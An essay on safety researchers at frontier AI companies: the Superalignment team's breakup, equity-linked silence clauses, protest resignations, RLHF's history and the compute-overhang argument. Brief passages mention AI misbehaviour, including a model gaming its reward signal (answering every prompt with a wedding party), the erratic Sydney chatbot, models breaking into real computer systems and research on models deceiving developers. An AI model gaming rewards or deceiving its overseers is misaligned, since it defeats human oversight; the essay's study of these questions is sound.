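If a company can rewrite its own rules, a lot depends on who works there when it does. Few people who worried about AI could found a laboratory or join a board, but many could apply for a job. Those who applied hoped to do safety research on the newest models, have a say in decisions, and be present if something went badly wrong.

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, suggested such jobs to many of its readers. Its *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) gives mostly practical reasons. Employees have stronger models and more computing power than outsiders, and those who write safety procedures can talk to the people who must follow them. 80,000 Hours thinks a person in a safety or security job can reduce the risk even if the company as a whole increases it.

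It also gives the case against taking these jobs, which is that the great majority of them, including those in marketing and design, speed up the technology. Applicants often say that somebody else would do the work anyway, but 80,000 Hours considers this argument weak. A company that offers someone a job expects them to do it better than the next candidate, and the high salaries suggest that good people are in short supply.

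An earlier version of the advice, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, listed the chance to shape a company's approach to governance and security among the main advantages. The August 2024 version omits this and tells readers that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to join. 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) explained that they decided on the revision in May 2024 because the events of the previous year had made them more concerned about such jobs. They still recommended some of the jobs for the work itself.

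### The Superalignment team

OpenAI's best-known safety team also broke up in May 2024. The company had announced it the previous July in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), with Sutskever and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, as its leaders. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, which OpenAI admitted it did not know how to do. The plan was to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability to do much of the work. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over the four years.

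OpenAI's safety staff were in a strong position, with a co-founder in charge, a budget and a public promise of 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it didn't cover computing power secured later. If a company's computing power quadruples every year, a fifth of today's total will be less than 0.1% of what it has in four years. OpenAI also wrote that it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted other teams' work towards the 20%.

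*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to the promised share. One said nobody had told the team whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or most of it in the fourth year. The team got an ordinary quarterly allocation, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips.

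Most of the sources said the shortage got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough standing to win arguments about computing power. Another source said the problem had existed from the start. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not comment, but Leike wrote under his own name that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power.

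Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other, and OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 other members. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had not managed to change the company's culture as head of alignment, but in a final message to OpenAI's employees he said he believed they could, and that he was counting on them (quoted in Goldman 2024).

OpenAI said it was moving the researchers into its wider research organisation. Altman and Brockman wrote that safety needed "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing of the models the company was building. Holmes took this defence seriously in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, though he thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. Researchers who work beside the people training a model may well influence it more than a separate team would. But outsiders will find it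 much harder to tell whether a company is supporting its safety work if no team or budget is labelled "safety".

By August about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left, Fortune (2024) reported. Leike and the co-founder John Schulman both went to Anthropic, so they were still working inside a frontier company. At the end of 2024, OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and worried about a few companies gaining too much power. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Rosie Campbell, a member of that team, testified in 2026 that OpenAI had let its members look for other jobs in the company, but that she saw none in which she could do the work she wanted.

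Employees can force an AI company to change course if nearly all of them threaten to quit. OpenAI's staff did this in November 2023, but to bring Sam Altman back as CEO rather than to make AI safer. A team of 25 could not make a comparable threat.

### Decisions that safety staff changed

There are few public examples of safety staff changing a company's decisions. One is from 2018, when OpenAI decided not to sell a digital currency, partly because its safety team objected. More recently, 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* credits OpenAI employees with winning "meaningful clarifications and commitments" from the company about its political activities. This description is 80,000 Hours' own, and the page is meant to persuade employees that they have influence.

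Google's record looks no better in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee's 2026 account of powerful people and institutions failing, one after another, to keep their promises about AI ethics under pressure. The writer resigned after concluding that the restrictions in a Google contract were even weaker than OpenAI's, and warns that readers cannot verify the descriptions of private conversations.

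The best-documented case is OpenAI's decision to stop making departing employees promise not to criticise it, but that took a resignation and a news story.

### Silence in exchange for equity

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI had to sign a separation agreement with a strict non-disparagement clause or lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. OpenAI could also take back the equity of anyone who signed and then criticised the company in public or admitted that the clause existed.

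Equity can make up much of a researcher's pay, so this was a serious threat. The secrecy made matters worse, because outsiders could not tell whether former employees who said nothing were satisfied with OpenAI or afraid of losing their equity, and so could not rely on their silence as a good sign.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign. The news site Vox published the terms in May, just after the Superalignment leaders resigned. Altman replied that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would correct the agreements. Even if he was right, the threat could still keep people quiet. Some of the people who spoke to Kahn that month asked for anonymity because they feared for their equity.

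Christiano, who had signed in 2021, first discussed his agreement publicly in September 2026. A reader who asked him about it understood it to include a lifelong promise not to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with its employees, suppliers and investors. Christiano confirmed that he had signed the standard agreement but disagreed with this interpretation. He said he had held no OpenAI equity when he went to work for the US government, and still held none. Another reader, who had raised the agreement as a concern, found his explanation fairly reasonable.

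It still came five years late. In *What just happened?*, Ngo writes that the biggest problems arise when others trust a company because they don't know that people who work there would never criticise it. He calls Christiano the most influential example and says he did no better himself. Anthropic's critics have found similar terms in some of its severance agreements, so the practice was not limited to OpenAI.

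### Being heard after leaving

Kokotajlo told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". He later founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI development might go. Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance work, became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute.

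In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal activity, and that many of the dangers of AI did not yet fall under any law. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies to tolerate open criticism and not punish employees who went public after other channels had failed.

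California has since enacted part of what the signatories asked for. SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees responsible for managing the most serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people within the company. The largest developers must also give them an anonymous way to report internally. But the signatories' most ambitious request was protection for people who take their concerns to the press, and the law does not provide it. The law would also be little use to someone whose complaint is that the whole industry is moving too fast.

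These are real achievements, but people listened to Kokotajlo largely because he had worked at OpenAI. The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit makes this point in the discussion of *What just happened?*, where Ngo holds Kokotajlo up as an example of integrity. Kulveit argues that if Kokotajlo had had even more foresight, he would never have joined OpenAI, and hardly anyone would have noticed him. He adds that Ngo's own audience comes partly from his years at DeepMind and OpenAI.

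Kulveit has experienced the alternative. In early 2023, his research group discussed several ways to get more out of language models, such as giving them space to work through a problem as people do on paper. The group wrote nothing about these ideas, to avoid speeding up the field. Others developed similar ideas anyway, and his group got almost no credit for holding back. It also had trouble keeping staff and raising money.

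So joining a company to learn what it is doing and then warn the public is a better plan than it may first seem. But a person who does this will probably help the company while they are there, and they may no longer want to warn the public when the time comes. Few of the people who left OpenAI in 2024 became as well known as Kokotajlo.

### Money, status and judgement

Ngo doubts that most people can manage this. He writes that he joined OpenAI in large part because he wanted money, prestige and closeness to power, and that working there can distort a person's reasoning further. He describes employees "flinching away" from thoughts that would set them against powerful people. He recalls taking Altman at his word that moving quickly towards AGI would help safety. He fully accepted that Altman had been insincere only when he heard of Altman's plans to raise enormous sums for chip factories,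 which contradicted that argument.

Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted also warned that colleagues could change a new employee's mind through social influence alone. 80,000 Hours thought a complete reversal of views was unlikely, because the leading companies were at least somewhat concerned about the risks. It also described "golden handcuffs", pay so high that some employees stay longer than they think they should.

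Ngo's confession is believable because it makes him look bad. But it doesn't show how common the problem is, and an employee who becomes less worried may simply have heard a good argument. Critics outside the companies have their own rewards, including attention. It's easy to accuse anyone of motivated reasoning, so it helps to have something to check. Ngo suggests that people state publicly which beliefs a decision depends on, and admit when those beliefs turn out to be false or they change their minds. The Anthropic employee who wrote down in advance what would make him resign has done something close to this.

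Kulveit agrees that incentives distort people's judgement but doubts that appeals to integrity will help much. He says most people cannot keep turning down money and status in a healthy way. Their beliefs shift until the well-paid job seems harmless or even useful; they rarely decide to endanger the world for a salary. Intelligence doesn't protect them, because clever people invent cleverer justifications. Some people resist by letting fear of catastrophe override everything else they want, which Kulveit thinks is unhealthy and bad for research. He would rather change the incentives so that people don't have to sacrifice themselves.

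John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that he could probably earn ten times as much by working on capabilities, but would much rather not die. He has trained himself to treat the pull of mainstream status as a trap. Kulveit believes him, but says he knows only tens of people who can resist that pull. Ngo answered that he was mainly trying to influence a few leaders, whose example would make it easier for everyone else.

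Ngo may be right about leaders, but Kulveit's objection is more serious for a plan to change companies by filling them with worried employees, because that plan needs hundreds of people to keep their judgement. Incentives could change first among funders, who could have supported Kulveit's own group for the work it chose not to publish.

### Resigning in protest

On 8 September 2026, Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic because of its race with OpenAI. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed his concerns. Coxon also asked other employees to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

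Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI, where he had worked before. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would force it to cut corners later.

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out that others had said much the same before him. The timing probably helped, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that summer that their models had broken into real computer systems.

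That week, a post on LessWrong urged worried employees to stay, refuse to do harmful work, and make the company decide whether to fire them. It argued that firing someone for a moral objection would embarrass the company and upset their colleagues, while someone who resigned would probably be replaced by a person with fewer scruples. Refusing also means risking being fired every day, which might convince people more than a single dramatic gesture.

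Many readers disagreed. They expected a rich company to give the objector a harmless job and wait for a better excuse to fire them. Outsiders can see that someone has resigned, but they can't easily check a claim to be resisting from within, and the person making it may be fooling themselves. Some thought that respectable employees give a company moral cover even if they do nothing harmful themselves. Others pointed to the research organisations that former employees have founded. One reader, who suspected that Coxon had arranged press coverage beforehand, advised anyone planning to resign to find an interested journalist first.

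Coxon's example favours resigning, at least for someone who wants the public to listen, but it is weaker evidence that resigning changes a company. Amodei published his call to slow down four days later, but he had already signed a statement on the subject in July, and there is no public evidence that Coxon influenced him.

Employees can also keep their jobs and say openly what they think, as *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025) urged. It argued that many people who join these companies to make AI safer privately consider the race unacceptably dangerous. Hubinger spoke out in this way when he answered Coxon's posts, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He told the public that the head of the relevant research shared Coxon's fears, which Coxon could not do. His statement also did not reduce Anthropic's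 safety staff. Huamani counted two current Anthropic employees who had publicly agreed with Coxon.

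## Building stronger models in order to study safety

Safety researchers who took jobs at AI companies in the late 2010s wanted to teach AI systems what people value, but no system of the time could reliably follow an instruction in plain English, let alone discuss whether it was a good one. Several of them concluded that somebody had to build better language models first.

Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model "strong enough that we can really have a meaningful conversation about human values". His colleague Geoffrey Irving remembered struggling to get models to obey instructions until the team thought, "let's just make the language models stronger". Ngo quotes both remarks in *What just happened?*.

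The argument, which Anthropic's founders later repeated, is reasonable. Researchers can test a way of correcting a model's aims only on a model that understands the correction. Experiments also expose bad ideas quickly, whereas a theory about machines that don't exist yet can stay wrong for years. But a model that understands instructions is also a much better product, so the plan depended on stronger models helping safety research more than they sped up the race between companies.

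The plan also depended on a later step called scalable oversight. People can't easily judge the work of an AI system far more capable than they are, so researchers look for ways to help them do it. Around 2018 Paul Christiano proposed combining many copies of a weaker, trusted system. Irving proposed having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, and Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, wanted people to evaluate AI systems with the help of other AI systems. All three ideas needed a model that could learn from human judgements, so the researchers started with that.

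### Training a model on people's ratings

A plain language model only continues text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. It produced three more writing assignments. Their new model, InstructGPT, wrote the story. They had made it from GPT-3 with RLHF, in four steps:

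1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate such answers, using about 13,000 prompts. This step is called supervised fine-tuning.
2. The model wrote several answers to each prompt in a set of about 33,000. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time from best to worst. Nine answers give 36 pairs to compare.
3. OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score that agreed with the rankings.
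4. The language model answered prompts from a third set of about 31,000. The reward model scored the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that it would score higher.

The third step trains a reward model, which gives each answer a score. If answers A and B have scores a and b, the model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability 1/(1 + e^(b−a)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the contractors' choices as well as possible.

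The fourth step needs a constraint because the reward model only approximates what people like. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* repeats Christiano's story of an OpenAI model that was rewarded for positive text and ended up answering every prompt with a description of a wedding party. To prevent this, OpenAI subtracted a penalty of β × log(p/q) from each score, where p is the probability of the answer under the new model, q is its probability under the model from step one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A model that moves far from the step-one model to get a high score therefore loses much of what it gained.

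### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) recalls that before 2017 most researchers thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. When he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered a test with simulated feedback, but his manager, Amodei, persuaded him to use real people. The first project taught simple behaviours to simulated robots and to programs playing Atari games. Irving then built a larger team to try the method on language models. The team finished its first project in 2019, while others at OpenAI were working on GPT-2.

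Amodei pushed OpenAI to scale up from its first GPT model to GPT-2 and then GPT-3, partly by arguing that this would help alignment research. As Ngo understands it, Christiano opposed this and Irving supported it. Amodei led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised chips, and Ngo believes he also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China. GPT-3 was meant to let people talk to an AI about their values, but OpenAI sold software developers access to it before anyone had trained it to follow instructions.

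Ouyang and colleagues presented InstructGPT as alignment research. They acknowledged that they were improving current systems rather than addressing problems that would arise only with superhuman ones, but this let them find out quickly what worked. They also saw RLHF as a building block for later methods.

InstructGPT's commercial value was just as clear. OpenAI trained it largely on prompts from its customers and tested it in products they used. For the largest model, the RLHF step took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. The researchers concluded that, for these customers, aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones. Soon after the release, a researcher wrote in *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* that "even purely capabilities focused folks should be interested".

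Ouyang and colleagues had a good reason to want a method that sells. If aligning a model makes it perform worse, which they call an "alignment tax", companies will be tempted to use unaligned models. A cheap method that customers like avoids this problem. But because such a method serves both safety and sales, an outsider can't tell from the research alone which the researchers cared about more.

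WebGPT, a version of GPT that could browse the internet, had a weaker justification. Its leader, the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, argued roughly that models would be more honest if they could look things up. Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, recalls that this argument persuaded several alignment researchers to work on it. A commenter on his post who was on the reinforcement-learning team at the time remembers telling everyone involved that the reasoning was obviously bad.

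OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A researcher who was on the team around then described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", because WebGPT already had the question-and-answer format and RLHF. Ngo can't clearly recall whether or how the team justified the launch on safety grounds. By January 2023, ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users, according to a UBS estimate that a reader quoted in the discussion of Christiano's retrospective.

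### Sparrow and Claude

Irving took the same ideas to DeepMind. Demis Hassabis thought language was of limited value to an AI with no experience of the physical world. Irving answered that language contains the knowledge of people who have that experience. In 2020 he and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF.

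Ngo remembers hearing two safety arguments for this work. Some people said that good safety research needed larger models. Others said that language models were a safer route to AGI than DeepMind's usual approach of training agents in virtual worlds by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Ngo now doubts that the second group was sincere, because people who feared reinforcement learning should have been reluctant to pioneer reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This is some evidence of insincerity, but someone could reasonably think it safer to add a little reinforcement learning to a model that imitates human text than to train an agent that way from the start.

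Sparrow's title presented it as alignment research, and it became important for Gemini, Google's main AI model. Hassabis had expected it to fail because the method seemed too easy. He said afterwards, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Irving later moved to the British government's AI Security Institute. He wrote that safety work inside companies also speeds up AI, and that he thought the arguments for such work were often correct but found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

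Anthropic's first paper, "A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment", made the most open case for building stronger models in order to study safety. It set out to train an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. It argued that people who can tackle a problem directly need a good excuse not to, and that alignment researchers had one only until large language models provided a capable general-purpose AI to work on. Ngo objects that Anthropic was inventing an assistant so that it would have something to align, rather than making an existing one safer.

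Anthropic then trained an assistant with RLHF and later replaced much of the human feedback with feedback from AI. This work led to Claude, which now earns the company billions of dollars a month.

### What the raters preferred

People debating whether RLHF sped up AI often cite the finding that raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. RLHF seemed to help more than making the model over a hundred times larger.

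Ngo cites this result against Christiano but misdescribes the comparison, adding in brackets that the losing model had gone through supervised fine-tuning. The small model beat plain GPT-3 and GPT-3 prompted with worked examples. Ouyang and colleagues did fine-tune a 175-billion-parameter model in this way, but they used it as a baseline for comparing the others and didn't claim that the small model beat it. The hundredfold figure therefore compares RLHF with no training in following instructions. It can't show how much RLHF adds to imitation, which is what Ngo and Christiano disagree about.

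In the same paper, raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter RLHF model to a supervised model of the same size 73% of the time, and to plain GPT-3 85% of the time. RLHF therefore had a clear advantage over imitation, but this result doesn't suggest a factor of a hundred.

Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, pointed out to Ngo that the model had probably overfitted, because OpenAI had trained it to please its raters. Ouyang and colleagues had checked for one version of this problem by hiring new raters who had produced none of the training data. These raters preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original raters did. In a separate test, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters whose choices they had trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other raters.

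The model had therefore learned more than the tastes of 40 particular people. But the new raters came from the same suppliers, and both groups may have liked answers that look good at a glance. Ngo first wrote that Barnes's caveat didn't change his point much, but when a reader pressed him, he conceded that it could bring the hundredfold figure "a long way down".

The results for safety were more mixed than those for usefulness. On tasks that required it to use only a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect, but had no advantage without that request. It was much more toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for toxicity, and it was no less biased. OpenAI had prioritized helpfulness during training, and in most cases the model followed instructions even if that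 could cause harm. In 2022, RLHF mainly improved how well a model did what its user asked, which is also what customers pay for.

### Whether ChatGPT needed RLHF

Christiano argued in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". In the discussion that followed, he said ChatGPT had succeeded because OpenAI had trained it to talk to the public as an assistant and made it easy to use, and because people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought the effect would have been "very similar" if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good conversations instead of using RLHF.

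Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed strongly. He thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Earlier chatbots had failed mostly because companies could not stop them from saying controversial things, and he believed RLHF gave developers much finer control than imitation did.

Habryka also thought safety researchers were changing their story. In earlier conversations, they had defended the work by telling him it might well not happen without them, so they could hardly say now that somebody else would have done it. Christiano answered that he had always expected RLHF to happen eventually, and that Schulman would have done it or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman was partly motivated by safety, so his example didn't show what people who didn't care about safety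 would have done.

OpenAI had released one model trained to imitate answers that people had rated highly and another trained with RLHF, which allows a rough comparison. One person who had used OpenAI's models most days for a year found the gain from RLHF hard to see. Another had been unimpressed by the first model in small Turing tests and found ChatGPT much better at dialogue. Both models learned from human ratings, so the comparison can't show what a chatbot would be like without them.

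Habryka found better support in February 2023, when Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became notorious for hostile and erratic answers. Gwern guessed that Microsoft had not used RLHF. Habryka considered Sydney too unruly to be a viable product. Another participant blamed poor training in general, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not.

RLHF probably did more to make terrible answers rare than to make good answers better. Companies care a lot about terrible answers when deciding whether to release a chatbot, so Christiano's "very similar" seems too strong. Habryka also overstated his case, because ChatGPT had a better underlying model than GPT-3 and a free, convenient chat window. The two men ended up closer than they began. Christiano could accept the $10 billion as part of a $200–500 billion total, and their estimates of how much ChatGPT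 had hastened AGI differed by only weeks.

### Christiano's defence of the work

Christiano's main defence of RLHF, which doesn't depend on ChatGPT, is that researchers can seldom make progress on hard alignment problems until they have tried the basic solution. If nobody has built RLHF, few people will care about a proposal to fix its future failures, and nobody can check whether those failures happen. Building it also teaches researchers how to put ideas into practice. He worries that a field that avoided all commercially useful problems might do no engineering at all. He also argues that holding RLHF back would only have led to faster progress later.

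In a footnote he added much later, he made a "wild" guess at the harm. He thought his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent over that period, and had perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. By that estimate, he was among the hundred people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten.

He also acknowledged what he called the most compelling argument that his work had little impact. RLHF was meant to lead to debate and similar methods, but most of that follow-up work did poorly on models like GPT-3. He had underestimated the size of model it needed by a factor of about a hundred. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for companies to develop RLHF for their own reasons, and meanwhile worked on ideas that suited smaller models.

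Christiano thought the best argument that safety researchers had done harm was about their part in training language models, not their work on RLHF. This seems right, because RLHF helps most when a model already has abilities people want to use, and those abilities came mainly from scaling. Christiano says he didn't support scaling for GPT-2.

### The charge that "alignment research" lost its meaning

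By 2022 OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had all built chatbots with RLHF, and safety-minded researchers had been central to the work at each company. These researchers often argued that if they didn't do it, somebody else would. Ngo points out that the somebody else was most likely a safety-minded researcher at one of the other two companies, making the same argument.

Ngo thinks the field did more for capabilities than for alignment and failed to hold people to account for it, though he doesn't claim to know that faster progress was bad for the world. He describes how the justifications became increasingly indirect. Christiano's early theoretical work addressed the central problem of alignment. His work on RLHF was meant to lead to more research of that kind, and Amodei's larger models were meant to help with RLHF. By then the connection to the original problem was very hard to check, and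 almost nobody questioned it in public. Ngo concludes that "alignment research" no longer describes work that is reliably good for the world, and that people should stop using the term as a rallying cry.

There is some quantitative evidence that safety and capabilities work have blurred together. *Safetywashing* examined whether AI safety tests measure anything separate from general ability. About half of the tests it examined, including tests of how well a model matched human preferences, correlated strongly with general capabilities. A company could improve its scores on those tests simply by building a more capable model.

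Ngo also objects that Anthropic's early papers mostly counted biased or offensive speech as harmful. He thinks much of this work protects a company's brand or enforces political views. Most of OpenAI's alignment staff saw it as practice for guarding against more serious dangers. Anthropic later built filters to block help with biological weapons, which suggests the staff were partly right, though filtering offensive text doesn't make a model's own aims safer.

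Ngo retracted his claim that Amodei was unwilling to hold back even the paper on scaling laws. One reader had pointed to evidence that OpenAI kept the paper back for about six months, and another had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo had assumed otherwise because Amodei led the team and was the senior author, and he still found the source's story puzzling. The retraction removes one example of recklessness but doesn't change Amodei's role in scaling GPT-3.

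Ngo also became less sure that people should have foreseen the problem. A reader showed him that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of OpenAI, had praised its follow-up paper on using RLHF to summarise texts, because the researchers had realised that the method would fail under too much optimisation and had measured how much it could take. Ngo said this moved him somewhat towards thinking that RLHF had been "a reasonable bet at the time".

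### Sam Marks's reply

Sam Marks, who leads the scalable oversight team at Anthropic, wrote the most detailed reply. He said that he would have made the same choices as Christiano, and that if those choices had made things worse, he should change what he does. But he also wanted a careful account of the benefits, which he thought Ngo had assumed were close to zero.

Marks considers it basically inevitable that progress on alignment will help companies sell AI, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment failures. He also doesn't think researchers can keep alignment separate from capabilities, because people who study alignment will often need to ask questions about capabilities. He says avoiding those questions makes for bad science. Asking them in secret also slows progress.

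He also thinks researchers should try simple methods before complicated ones. If a debate between two AI systems seemed to produce better answers, researchers would need results from plain RLHF to tell whether the debate had helped or whether the human ratings alone explained the improvement. Practical applications also help researchers tell real insights from illusory ones. Marks thinks Ngo is too confident that he can recognise progress by argument alone.

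Finally, Marks argues that today's AI could be much worse. Current models could cause a great deal of havoc and mostly don't, although he admits they sometimes cause a moderate amount. They reason in text that people can read and monitor, and they are somewhat useful for work that can't be scored automatically, such as investigating an incident. He can imagine AI systems that are excellent at making money but useless for helping people understand their situation. He thinks we probably avoided this largely because developers built AI from language models. He does not defend everything Christiano said, and calls the arguments about preventing a later jump "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

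Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected but attributed most of this to luck. Other readers argued that companies would have fixed the obvious faults anyway, because they can't sell a model that misbehaves badly. If so, safety researchers who fix those faults early give the companies a better product sooner and gain no time for harder problems. One reader replied that a company will fix a fault long before the world would agree to stop and wait for a solution, so the early work may still matter.

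The objection is strong against work that makes chatbots polite and obedient, but weaker against research on whether models deceive their developers, because a deceptive model can sell well until someone discovers the deception.

Marks said he publishes less than he used to, partly because some of his research makes models more valuable, and to publish it he would have to argue with colleagues who don't want to help competitors. He said this might be a sign that he had chosen his projects badly. He compared people in his position to engineers who make weapons more accurate to spare civilians, knowing that this will also help their army fight. He advised people who want to improve the world against working to speed up their favourite AI company, and suggested METR, government testing institutes or a company's safety team instead.

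## Speeding up now to prevent a jump later

One of Christiano's arguments for developing RLHF was that holding it back would only have led to faster progress later. Others made the same argument for investing more, improving algorithms and releasing products early. They feared an overhang, a buildup of possible progress that somebody could later make in one sudden jump.

The oldest version of the argument is about hardware. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a world that already has enough computers to run many powerful AI systems by the time somebody develops the software. There can also be an overhang in spending, if companies could afford much larger training runs than they have tried, or in algorithms, if researchers have neglected easy improvements. Existing models may also have undiscovered abilities that better prompts or tools would bring out.

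People often don't say which kind of overhang they mean. In *Taboo compute overhang*, a LessWrong writer asked friends to define "hardware overhang" and got several different answers. The difference matters because a step that reduces one overhang can increase another. For example, a better algorithm uses up an easy improvement, but it also lets the world's existing chips do more.

### The case for going early

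Christiano made the most careful case in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), which defends publishing what current models can do. He was writing partly about agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task step by step. He argued that if companies spent billions on models but only millions on agents, the neglected improvements to agents would be "dry tinder". Once agents looked profitable, companies would invest heavily and performance would rise abruptly. He thought earlier investment would use up the easy improvements sooner and slow progress later.

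He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would give back half a day later on, though he was sympathetic to estimates from zero to 0.9 days. The trade can still be worthwhile because he thinks time is worth more when AI is more powerful, since researchers can then study dangerous failures in the laboratory and governments respond mainly to what AI can already do. If a later day is worth twice as much as a day now, the half-day returned makes up for the day lost. The trade is clearly good if a later day is worth four times as much, and always bad if no time comes back.

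Christiano also imagines that humanity had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, with more researchers and with more, but worse, computers. He thinks the world would have been safer because further progress would have been slower and easier to regulate. Nobody could easily have multiplied the spending again, and AI would already have been using much more of the world's hardware.

Altman used the argument to explain why OpenAI was moving fast. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), he wrote that a gradual transition would give people time to try the technology, adapt the economy and make rules while the stakes were fairly low. He said many at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. They thought an early arrival would leave "less of a compute overhang", as quoted in the LessWrong post *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, and it seemed to make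 coordination easier. A reader of the post doubted the point about coordination, because ChatGPT seemed to have brought AGI closer while making coordination harder.

### A toy example

Suppose the largest training run costs $100 million today, and its cost alone determines what the model can do. On a steady path, the cost rises tenfold every two years. On a catch-up path, companies hold it flat for four years, then catch up to the steady path within one year. On a delayed path, they hold it flat for four years, but then it can only grow at the old rate.

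| Year | Steady path | Catch-up path | Delayed path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| 2 | $1 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| 4 | $10 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| 5 | $32 billion | $32 billion | $0.32 billion |
| 6 | $100 billion | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| 8 | $1,000 billion | $1,000 billion | $10 billion |

Suppose a $1 billion run gives the first clear warnings and a $10 billion run produces a dangerous model. That model arrives after 4 years on the steady path and about 4.8 years on the catch-up path, so four years of restraint delay it by only ten months. On the catch-up path, the cost of the largest run grows 316-fold in the fifth year, whereas on the steady path it never grows more than about 3.2-fold in a year. This faster growth shortens the time between the first warnings and the dangerous model from two years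 to about five months. If society needs those warnings to prepare, the restraint may have made things worse.

On the delayed path, the dangerous model arrives after eight years, with two years of warning and no jump. In this case, restraint gains four years without reducing safety.

Which of these outcomes occurs depends on whether some other input stays scarce and grows at its own pace, whatever AI companies do. Suppose the input is chips. If factories keep expanding to supply games, phones and ordinary computing, AI companies that hold back will find plenty of chips when they resume, and they can catch up. Companies that went early would have reached the limit on chips sooner and had to slow down. But if factories expand mainly because AI companies order more chips, restraint stops the expansion too, and no surplus builds up. A company that rushes ahead then increases the supply of chips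 rather than just using up what was already available.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares the same two extremes and puts the truth somewhere in between. There are reasons to lean towards simple delay. Companies learn from each large run how to do the next one. Successful AI products also bring in revenue, investors and talented staff, which speed up further progress, and a company that holds back gets less of all three.

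### Chips and money since 2023

In February 2024, a year after Altman's essay, the Wall Street Journal reported that he was talking to the United Arab Emirates and other investors about raising up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. In *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, the journalist Garrison Lovely predicted that Altman would not get that much. But even 1% would have nearly doubled the previous year's spending on chip-making equipment. Lovely pointed out that more chips would increase the overhang Altman had said he was worried about.

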